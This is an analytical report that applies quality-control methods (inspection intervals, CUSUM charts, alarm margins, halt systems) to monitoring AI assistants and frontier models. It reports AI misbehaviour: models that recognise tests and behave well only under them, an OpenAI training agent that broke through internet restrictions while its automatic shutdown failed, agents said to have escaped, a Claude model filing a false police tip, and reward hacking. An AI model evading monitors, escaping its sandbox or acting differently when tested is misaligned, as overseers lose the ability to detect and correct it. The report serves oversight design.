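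*C*(*h*) = (*a* + *αF*)/*h* + *λLh*(1/*P* − ½).

Longer intervals reduce the first part and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

*h* = √[(*a* + *αF*) / (*λL*(1/*P* − ½))].

In *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval*, Deeb and Hryniewicz (2004) derived a more general formula for production runs of limited length. It reduces to the formula above when runs are long, repairs are cheap and false alarms are rare. They compared their formula with exact solutions. In one typical long-run case, the approximate interval was about 5 per cent too short, but the resulting loss differed from the best possible by only about 0.02 per cent. The formula is less accurate when tests are so far apart that a change is likely between one test and the next.

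### The interval for the assistant

Suppose a test of 400 prompts costs $20 to run and grade, and a false alarm wastes $2,000 of staff time. An unchanged assistant has a 0.34 per cent chance of seventeen or more failures, so false alarms add $6.80 to the cost of each test. Suppose also that the failure rate jumps from 2 to 6 per cent about once every 150 days, and that this costs $1,000 a day until somebody notices. A single test has about a 95 per cent chance of catching the jump. The best interval is then

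√[26.80 / ((1,000/150) × 0.553)] = 2.7 days.

| Days between tests | Tests and false alarms, per day | Unnoticed changes, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $26.80 | $3.70 | $30.50 |
| 2.7 | $9.90 | $9.90 | $19.90 |
| 7 | $3.80 | $25.80 | $29.60 |
| 30 | $0.90 | $110.50 | $111.40 |

Compared with testing at the best interval, daily or weekly testing costs only about 50% more, while monthly testing costs more than five times as much.

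The company will have to guess some of these figures, but because of the square root, an error in one of them changes the best interval by a smaller proportion. If the loss were $10,000 a day, the best interval would shrink from 2.7 days to a little under one. The figure of one change every 150 days is close to what Chauvin and colleagues found in their second study of rented models, about one lasting change every five months. Their first study, which used a stricter rule, suggested one every fourteen months, which would lengthen the interval to about 4.5 days.

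A smaller change can require more frequent tests. A rise from 2 to 3 per cent causes a quarter as many extra failures, so suppose it costs $250 a day. A single test has less than a 10 per cent chance of catching it, so the company needs about ten tests on average, and the best interval falls to 1.3 days. A CUSUM chart would need fewer tests, but the formula doesn't apply to it directly. The formula assumes that every test after the change has the same chance of raising the alarm, whereas on a CUSUM chart that chance depends on the evidence already collected. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* argues that a widely used formula from 1986 gives wrong results for such charts.

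Duncan's model also assumes that changes arrive at random at a constant average rate. If a vendor starts altering its AI model more often, the company should test more often. *Determining the most appropriate sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986) used Duncan's model in a procedure that changes the sampling interval whenever the rate of disturbances appears to have shifted.

*The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012) found, in a related model, that the best interval between tests shrinks towards zero when testing is free. In the same model, when tests are expensive and the interval is too long, the expected cost of an unnoticed fault can be so high that it is better not to start the process at all. A company could reach the same conclusion about an assistant that it can't afford to test often enough.

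Duncan's approach is weakest where the harm doesn't build up over time. An assistant that gives bad answers for two days does roughly twice the damage of one that gives them for one day, and the formula fits that case well. But if a changed assistant publishes the customer database within an hour, almost all of the loss occurs before the next test, whether the company tests daily or weekly.

### Testing again after a suspicious result

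The interval between measurements can vary. *Economic Design of a Partially Dynamic Control Chart* (1989) notes that constant intervals are convenient to administer but not necessarily optimal, and proposes intervals of random length. Random timing would keep the company from always testing at the same point in a daily rhythm like the one Tschisgale and Wulff reported.

A chart with variable sampling intervals instead uses the latest result to decide when to test next. Suppose the company has been testing once a day and switches to this method. It now treats twelve to sixteen failures as suspicious and tests again after an hour. After eleven or fewer failures, it waits almost 27 hours. An unchanged assistant gives a suspicious result about 11 per cent of the time, so the company still runs one test a day on average, and false alarms are no more frequent.

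If the failure rate rises to 3 per cent, nearly half the results will be suspicious, so variable sampling will schedule tests closer together and cut the average time to an alarm from 9.7 days to 6.0. If the rate jumps to 20 per cent, the next test will almost certainly raise the alarm under either schedule. Variable sampling then detects the change slightly later, after about 13 hours instead of 12, because the usual wait between tests is longer. It helps with changes that are hard to see, but how quickly an abrupt change is detected depends mostly on how soon the next ordinary test comes.

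These figures assume that a repeat test gives independent evidence. Two tests an hour apart may run on the same busy servers, and a prompt that always fails will fail again. The company should draw new prompts of similar difficulty for the repeat, or at least check how closely results an hour apart usually agree.

### Growth between one model and the next

A developer's newest model is usually more capable than the one before, so longer intervals between evaluations let capabilities grow more before they are measured. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a rough measure of this growth. METR (2026) noted in January that, in its original data, the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model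 capabilities are improving rapidly*.

If the horizon doubles every *T* months, it grows over *h* months by a factor of

2^(*h*/*T*).

| Time between evaluations | Growth if the doubling time is 7 months | Growth if it is 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

Models now improve about as much between quarterly evaluations as they did between half-yearly ones at the older rate. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on their new, harder tasks. Six months of growth at the current rate would raise that to about 86 hours, roughly two working weeks.

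The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A 10 per cent error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put growth over six months between about 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis also couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the doubling time itself could change. As of January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

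A given multiple of task length also does not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that thirty-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to thirty minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple of task length, which gives some reassurance about using growth factors for today's models, whose horizons are many hours long.

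### Why no calendar interval limits a jump

All the growth factors in the table assume that ability grows smoothly. If it also jumps by a factor of *J* at some moment between two evaluations, total growth is

*J* × 2^(*h*/*T*).

As the interval *h* shrinks, the second factor approaches 1, but the product never falls below *J*. Testing monthly instead of yearly would limit how long a tenfold jump goes unnoticed, but the jump would still be tenfold.

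Even if capabilities improve smoothly, users receive the gains in steps. If a developer releases a model every four months and keeps to the 3.6-month doubling time, each release is about 2.2 times as capable on this scale as the last. An outsider who tests the latest model every month will measure the same one four times. If one of those tests falls just before each release, people will use every new model for almost a month before the outsider tests it.

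An evaluation that must finish before release can reveal a capability jump before customers have access, though it doesn't make the jump smaller. The *λ* in Duncan's formula should therefore count only unannounced changes.

### Choosing the events

The start of a training run is a useful trigger because a developer can then schedule tests and decide in advance what would stop the run. But it doesn't indicate when a new ability will appear, and some of the abilities that Baherwani and colleagues studied emerged in less than 1 per cent of a run. If a developer tested saved copies of the model every week during a three-month run, the tests would measure a leap in ability halfway through within a week of its appearance, with about five weeks of training left.

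Tests can be scheduled by growth in training compute instead of by the calendar. Developers often measure this growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as though they were extra computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustrative case in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A test at every fourfold increase would then come about every seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, the tests would come twice as often under the same rule.

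But compute is a poor guide to gains from a new training method, and it doesn't change at all when an assistant gets a new tool. An assistant that could only answer questions can send emails once the company connects it to a mail server. Its weights are the same, so neither a compute trigger nor a test of the old 400 prompts would show the difference. The company needs to test the assistant with the new tool before customers can use it, and test again before letting the assistant make payments or change files.

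A new deployment is also a reason to measure again. A model that was safe enough for a hundred trained employees may not be safe enough for a million members of the public, or for long unsupervised work inside the developer's own systems. Internal use should have its own check because a model can do harm there before public release.

All these triggers depend on someone recognising the event, which Anthropic at first failed to do with its server change of August 2025. A fixed schedule is still worth having because it also covers changes that nobody thought to treat as events.

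### What Anthropic's policy has required

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in force from September 2023, combined both kinds of trigger. It called for evaluations every three months and at every fourfold increase in effective compute. The tests were also meant to include a buffer, giving warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the warning in one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level.

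The interval works as a guarantee only if ability grows predictably with compute and the testers know where the dangerous level is. In its review of October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. The company had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then growing fairly smoothly with scale, an assumption that a jump in ability would break.

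The same review found that the latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said the delay had improved their quality, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for example with better prompts or several attempts. With a doubling time of seven months, the longer interval raised the growth between evaluations from about 1.3-fold to 1.8-fold. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, growth over the six-month interval would be 3.2-fold.

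Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The new version introduced Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of all its deployed models together. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its timing rules are:

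- Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.
- When it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis.
- It does the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research.

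Just before a new Risk Report comes out, the previous one can describe Anthropic's models as they were seven months earlier. At the current rate, the frontier could grow about 3.8-fold in that time. The separate analyses are meant to cover large steps between reports, but they depend on whether Anthropic judges a model "significantly" more capable or more dangerous, not on a fixed amount of compute. The 30 days for an internal model also start when Anthropic makes that judgment, and staff may have been using the model for a while by then.

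These are deadlines for publication, and Anthropic can run its tests earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, describes a review before internal deployment and the monitoring of models during training. One limitation it lists is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Each Risk Report must discuss whether decisions made since the previous report to use the riskier models internally still seem reasonable. That can improve later decisions, but it comes too late to affect the ones under review.

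### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code

Other developers began with similar rules. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, a doubling takes just under four months and a sixfold increase almost ten.

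Events became more prominent in later versions. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covered new frontier models and significant changes in how the company deployed an existing one, such as letting customers fine-tune it. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most advanced models, it asks for a full risk assessment before release and lighter evaluations at trigger points that the developer sets in advance, which can be based on time, training compute, the stage of development, or changes in the model's tools and users. It also asks developers to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every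 six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. The 3.2-fold figure describes growth from one model to the next, so a half-yearly update on an existing model is less lax than it may seem. The update can still cover new tools or better ways of using that model.

### When the evaluation takes longer than the interval

Thorough evaluations take time, which makes it hard to run them often, as Anthropic's missed deadline illustrates on a small scale. Suppose an evaluation takes six weeks and the developer starts one every quarter. Just before each new result arrives, the latest one describes a model tested almost four and a half months earlier, and at the current rate the frontier would have grown 2.3-fold since then. Monthly evaluations would require running several at once or cutting each one short, and a hurried test can miss abilities that a longer one would find.

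Nobody could do an assessment like METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after every change to a system prompt, and time isn't the only constraint. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, yet much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis.

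The usual approach is to run simple tests often and follow up with more demanding ones when the simple tests flag a possible problem. Anthropic's October 2024 plans applied this to monitoring conversations, with a small model scanning the text and passing anything suspicious to a stronger one. OpenAI's April 2025 framework applied it to capabilities, with automated tests that could lead to a deeper investigation.

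Suppose a full evaluation costs $200,000, and a weekly automated test costs $500 and has a 2 per cent chance of triggering a full evaluation needlessly. In a year when the system's capabilities don't change, the developer would pay for 52 weekly tests, two scheduled full evaluations and about one needless one. The total would be roughly $630,000, compared with $2.4 million for a full evaluation every month.

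Whether the saving is worth it depends on why the cheap weekly test misses dangerous new abilities. If it catches one 80 per cent of the time and its misses are random, three weekly tests will catch more than 99 per cent of cases. If it misses an ability because none of its tasks require it, repeating the test won't help, and the developer will learn of the problem only from a full evaluation or an accident. The two scheduled evaluations are meant to catch such abilities, so they need to include tasks that the weekly test leaves out.

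## Alarm design: thresholds, blind spots and response time

The third premise of the case against process control is that an alarm based on past variation comes too late or means nothing. An alarm comes in time if

*w* + *d* + *r* < *H*,

where *w* is the wait until the next measurement, *d* is any further delay before the alarm goes off, *r* is the time people or machines take to respond, and *H* is the time between the change and unacceptable harm. The company can usually shorten the first three by spending more. It has much less influence over *H*, which can be anything from months to minutes.

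Suppose the assistant answers 5,000 customers a day and fails them as often as it fails the test prompts. The company considers 1,500 extra bad answers from a single fault unacceptable. If the failure rate rises from 2 per cent to 3, the assistant gives 50 extra bad answers a day and reaches that limit in 30 days. If the rate rises from 2 per cent to 20, it gives 900 extra bad answers a day and reaches the limit in 40 hours.

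| Change | Wait for the next daily test | Further delay | Response | Total | Time to unacceptable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline, once it reaches 3% failures | 1 day | 7 days | 2 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| Harmful update, 20% failures | 1 day | 1 hour | 2 hours | 27 hours | 40 hours |
| New ability to break into networks | 1 day | No limit if no test covers it | 2 hours | No limit | Perhaps minutes |

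A CUSUM chart catches the slow decline with time to spare, even when its delay is twice the average, as it sometimes will be. The harmful update leaves much less time. If the only engineer who can restore the old version is away for two days, the company will respond too late even though the alarm came in time. A better chart would save at most the hour that the test takes, so the company would do better to speed up its rollback or test twice a day.

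A single customer may cause serious harm by using the new ability to attack a hospital. Daily tests can't guarantee an alarm before that happens, however good the control chart is, so the company has to test the system before giving customers access.

Developers face the same problem with their own staff, who may use a new model long before the public does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a cooling-off period, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's plans. After training a new frontier model, a developer would wait some days before using it for AI research, to leave time for evaluations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.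 Under such a rule, work would stop by default, without waiting for an alarm.

### Setting the limit for a new ability

A control limit is the wrong alarm for a dangerous new ability because it only detects departures from the expected trend. If the best public models' time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from its current 27 hours, it will pass 80 hours in under six months. Even if models became dangerous at 80 hours, the series would still be in statistical control and no alarm would sound. The company needs a specification limit, which is set by what a model could do to people, regardless of what anyone expected.

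The alarm also has to be some way below the danger level. Let *D* be the danger level, *J* the largest plausible jump from one model to the next, and *E* the most by which a test could underestimate a model. A model that scores just under the alarm line *A* could really be at *A* + *E*, and its successor at *A* + *E* + *J*. For the successor to stay below the danger level, we need

*A* ≤ *D* − *J* − *E*.

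Scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index show how much the choice of *J* matters. 机器之心 reports a score of 179.4 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and scores of 181.8 and 186.3 for unreleased models from September and November 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger level is 195 and the tests are perfect. A margin of 6.9 points, the gap between Fable 5.2 and the November model, puts the alarm at 188.1. The November model passes, and the developer trains a successor. But OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o, and a jump that large would take the successor to 201.8, past the danger level. A margin of 15.5 points puts the alarm at 179.5, so both unreleased models would have set it off. With this wider margin, the developer would have to stop or add safeguards at the September model, which is 13 points below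 the danger level.

The largest jump so far is only a rough guide to the largest plausible one. If a developer has seen ten jumps, all produced by the same process, the next one has a one in eleven chance of being the largest yet. Getting that chance down to 1 per cent would take 99 past jumps, which no developer has. A new training method also makes the past jumps less relevant.

Some scales have no room for a margin. On the Zero Energy network, one version of OpenAI's models had no successes and the next succeeded in every completed run, so the jump covered the whole scale. Testers would need a finer measure, such as the number of steps completed before an attack fails.

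Under Anthropic's first policy, tests were meant to give warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, though the company had little more than rough estimates to show that they would. This margin works only if weaker signs of the dangerous ability are already visible at that point. In small models, some abilities have appeared within 1 per cent of a training run. If a dangerous ability appeared as abruptly, a test that early might find no sign of it.

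OpenAI classifies a model's cyber risk as Critical, its highest level, if the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might meet this definition, and described stronger monitoring and security. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model did meet it. Acting on preliminary evidence allows for errors in testing but not for a sudden jump in capability, because Astra already had its abilities by then.

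The main AI safety laws in California and New York apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had let capability grow without a matching increase in training compute. Anthropic wants a threshold of 10²⁵, which would restore some margin until algorithms improve again.

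### A hundred charts at once

One assistant can fail in many ways, so suppose the company runs 100 independent charts, each with its own 400 prompts a day and one false alarm every 2,500 days on average. Together they produce about one false alarm every 25 days. If each takes $2,000 of staff time, false alarms cost about $29,000 a year.

Whether staff keep taking the alarms seriously depends on how often real changes occur. The charts give about 15 false alarms a year. If they also catch 30 real changes a year, a third of all alarms are false, and most people would still investigate each one. If they catch only three, more than 80 per cent are false.

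The simplest correction is to divide the false-alarm budget equally. For one false alarm in 2,500 days across the whole set, each chart can have only one in 250,000 days. On a CUSUM chart this raises the threshold by ln 100, or 4.6, which has the following effect on the average delay:

| New failure rate | One false alarm in 2,500 days per chart | One in 2,500 days for all 100 charts |
|---|---|---|
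| 3% | 2,970 prompts (7.4 days) | 5,050 prompts (12.6 days) |
| 6% | 330 prompts (0.8 days) | 500 prompts (1.3 days) |
| 20% | 37 prompts (0.1 days) | 52 prompts (0.1 days) |

The correction adds almost no delay in detecting large jumps. The slow decline takes five days longer to detect, but is still caught well within its 30-day deadline.

Dividing the false-alarm budget unequally among the charts is sometimes better. Suppose the company accepts one false alarm every 100 days, which an equal split would make one every 10,000 days for each of the 100 charts. It could instead allow one every 1,000 days on each of the five charts that track the worst harms, and one every 19,000 days on each of the other 95. The five would then detect a rise to 6 per cent in about 300 prompts rather than 380, while the others would need about 410. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the budget, it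 grows much less on each of the 95 charts than it shrinks on each of the five.

Another way to cut false alarms is to repeat the test with new prompts before acting. If the two tests are independent, an unchanged assistant sets off the company's Shewhart chart both times only about once in 87,000 days, so 100 such charts would give a false alarm less than once every two years. When the failure rate has jumped to 6 per cent, the two tests still catch it about 90 per cent of the time, and the repeat adds perhaps an hour. The rule works very badly for a rise to 3 per cent, because the average time to an alarm goes from ten days to more than a hundred.

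Real charts are seldom independent. A server fault could affect all 100 at once and set off a burst of alarms with one cause. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but they come on fewer occasions, which makes them easier for staff to tolerate.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that several developers share alarm thresholds based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each threshold until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. His example of such a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

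Loss is attractive as an alarm because it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as ordinary tests. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the training stage that OpenAI regards as potentially risky. And a fall in loss might signal abilities that nobody has thought to test.

Pachocki didn't give a value for the first limit, but he expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. 机器之心 gives OpenAI's latest losses as 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. At the pace Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimated for 2026, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. If the danger began at 0.70 and the largest plausible step were the latest one, 0.029, the alarm would need to be set at 0.729, which is about a week's progress from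 the November model.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. His comparison used these models, with capability scores from Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
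|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

His next objection was that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. They could, for example, change how training winds down or train partly for a goal other than predicting the next piece of text. But to make a capability score look worse, they would have to either make the product worse or tell a lie that auditors could catch.

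The remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to chase scores. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through reinforcement learning together, the larger ones behaved better. Misalignment scores (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledged. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for recognising tests, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised the audit as a test. Kaplan also conceded that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

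Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one cuts it into 1.3 times as many tokens, that model's loss per token is 23 per cent lower. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, provided both companies used the same text.

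*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be very capable, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler version.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about research that developers complete but can't use while a limit is in force. If someone lifted or broke the limit, all those improvements could go into the next model at once. A cap on loss could therefore increase the largest plausible jump, and with it the margin that every other alarm needs. They still favour the proposal, because a temporary slowdown gives people more time and developers could amend the standard as its faults appeared.

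Kaplan's first objection is enough to rule out using loss as the only limit, but he too would keep loss as an early warning. He would combine it with capability scores measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A rule triggered by a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 140 would have flagged GPT-4.5, o1 and o3. But the capability score is available later than the loss, after the reinforcement learning that raised it.

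### When no alarm means little

The absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the test would probably have caught the problem. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. If its test misses the ability 20 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If the test misses it 90 per cent of the time, the chance is still about 9 per cent. The only direct way to measure how often a test misses a problem is to run it on models known to have that problem. Jerry Kaplan did this for drift, using models he had retrained on harmful advice.

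When no test covers an ability, the absence of an alarm gives no information about it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that the company's evaluations had missed in a model trained to work for long periods. Staff found them through limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring access for some users.

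A test can also become too easy. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. The best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Even a much stronger successor can gain at most 2.4 points. On a test of 50 problems, a model that averages 97.6 per cent has an upper control limit of about 104 per cent, so no improvement could raise an alarm. The company could still use such a test to check that a new version hadn't got worse.

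Weak elicitation hides abilities a model already has. Testers might give the model too little time, poor tools or badly chosen prompts. The error *E* in the margin formula is meant to cover this. The comparison between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models isn't quite fair, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 176.4 might have been higher in its best internal configuration.

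Models that recognise tests are the hardest case. If a model recognises a share *q* of the test prompts and always behaves well on those, the failure rate on the test is

(1 − *q*) × *p*,

where *p* is its failure rate with customers. Say an update raises *p* from 2 to 20 per cent and the new version recognises nine prompts in ten. It fails 2 per cent of the test, exactly as before, and the chart stays flat. If it recognises seven in ten, the measured rate is 6 per cent, and a CUSUM chart designed for that rate needs about 330 prompts instead of 37. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested as their loss falls, so the problem will probably get worse.

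The company can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of real conversations, which the model has no reason to treat differently from the rest. It would need people or a reliable judge to grade them. Customers are already using the model by then, so the check helps with harms that build up over days but is too late for those that happen at once.

### From the alarm to a halt

On 20 September 2026 an AI agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The run was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

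OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a system that ends a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Whenever a job asks the model for more output, the servers check whether it still has permission. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the 35 seconds to a layer that stores these permissions briefly, and says OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate. If Control Room breaks down, the servers refuse all requests. That is a sensible rule for any monitor, because otherwise operators could mistake a broken monitor for one that has detected no problems.

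If this had worked in September and the flag had triggered it at once, the model would have had about 16 minutes instead of two and three quarter hours. Whether that is fast enough depends on the harm. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into Zero Energy, so either response time would have interrupted an attack like that. A model sending a stolen file to the internet might need only seconds. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to the 日本時事新聞 report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

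The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to decide. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in that time. An unanswered alarm therefore stops the run, even overnight. False alarms can also interrupt expensive work, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep them rare. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

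After the September breach, OpenAI also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more adversarial testing. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. This alarm governed in the sense that it led to a binding decision, but OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and judged for itself when it had met them. It was also the second such pause in about two months. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the security upgrades after an earlier incident had proved insufficient.

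A fast halt doesn't help if nobody notices the problem. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). By the time anyone knew about the tip, it was too late for a halt to stop it. The police had marked it as spam, so it apparently did little damage. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

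## Improvement loops and AI management standards

After the company takes a failing assistant offline, someone still has to find out what went wrong and keep it from happening again. Organisations usually do this through an improvement loop. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for this loop in any organisation that provides or uses AI, and outside auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. The approach depends on learning from one failure in time to prevent the next, which is much harder when the next model differs greatly from the last.

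### From Shewhart to ISO

Moen and Norman (2010), in *Circling Back*, trace the loop to Shewhart's 1939 book. Shewhart described mass production as three steps (specification, production and inspection) and argued that they should form a circle. He thought they matched the steps of scientific method: forming a hypothesis, running an experiment and testing the hypothesis. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, who had edited the lectures behind the book, taught a four-step version in Japan in 1950: design the product, make it, sell it, and find out how it performs in use. According to the management writer Masaaki Imai, Japanese executives reworked this into Plan-Do-Check-Act, though no one has claimed to have created it.

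In a 1990 letter to Moen, Deming asked for "PDSA, not the corruption PDCA", with "Study" in place of "Check". In 1991 Moen and two co-authors added that the team must predict the result of a change before trying it, then compare the prediction with what happened. Suppose the company retrains its assistant on legal questions and failures drop from eight a day to four, which meets its target. But if the improvement came entirely from medical questions, the company doesn't know why the retraining worked and has little reason to expect the gain to last through the next update.

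ISO's quality standards have used the cycle since 2000. ISO now gives all its management standards the same clause numbers and core text, so that a company can run quality, security and AI management as one system. The AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, follows this structure, according to the preview in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2025).

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The Japanese Standards Association, or JSA, publishes the shared text with a Japanese translation. Its July 2026 version contains these duties:

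| Subject | What the organisation must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Measure performance, evaluate the results and keep evidence of them | What to measure, how and when |
| Internal audit | Check at planned intervals, with impartial auditors, that the management system works | How often, and by what methods |
| Management review | Have top management look at trends in results, audits and failures at planned intervals | How often, and what to change |
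| Corrective action | Respond when something breaks a requirement, look for the cause, and check that any correction worked | Whether the cause needs further action |
| Changes | Plan changes to the management system, control planned changes in operations, and review the effects of unintended ones | How to control them |

ISO/IEC 42001 adds duties specific to AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people and society, including the effects of foreseeable misuse. Designated managers must approve the plan for treating those risks and accept any remaining risk. An annex lists controls, and the organisation can leave out any of them if it documents why. The organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

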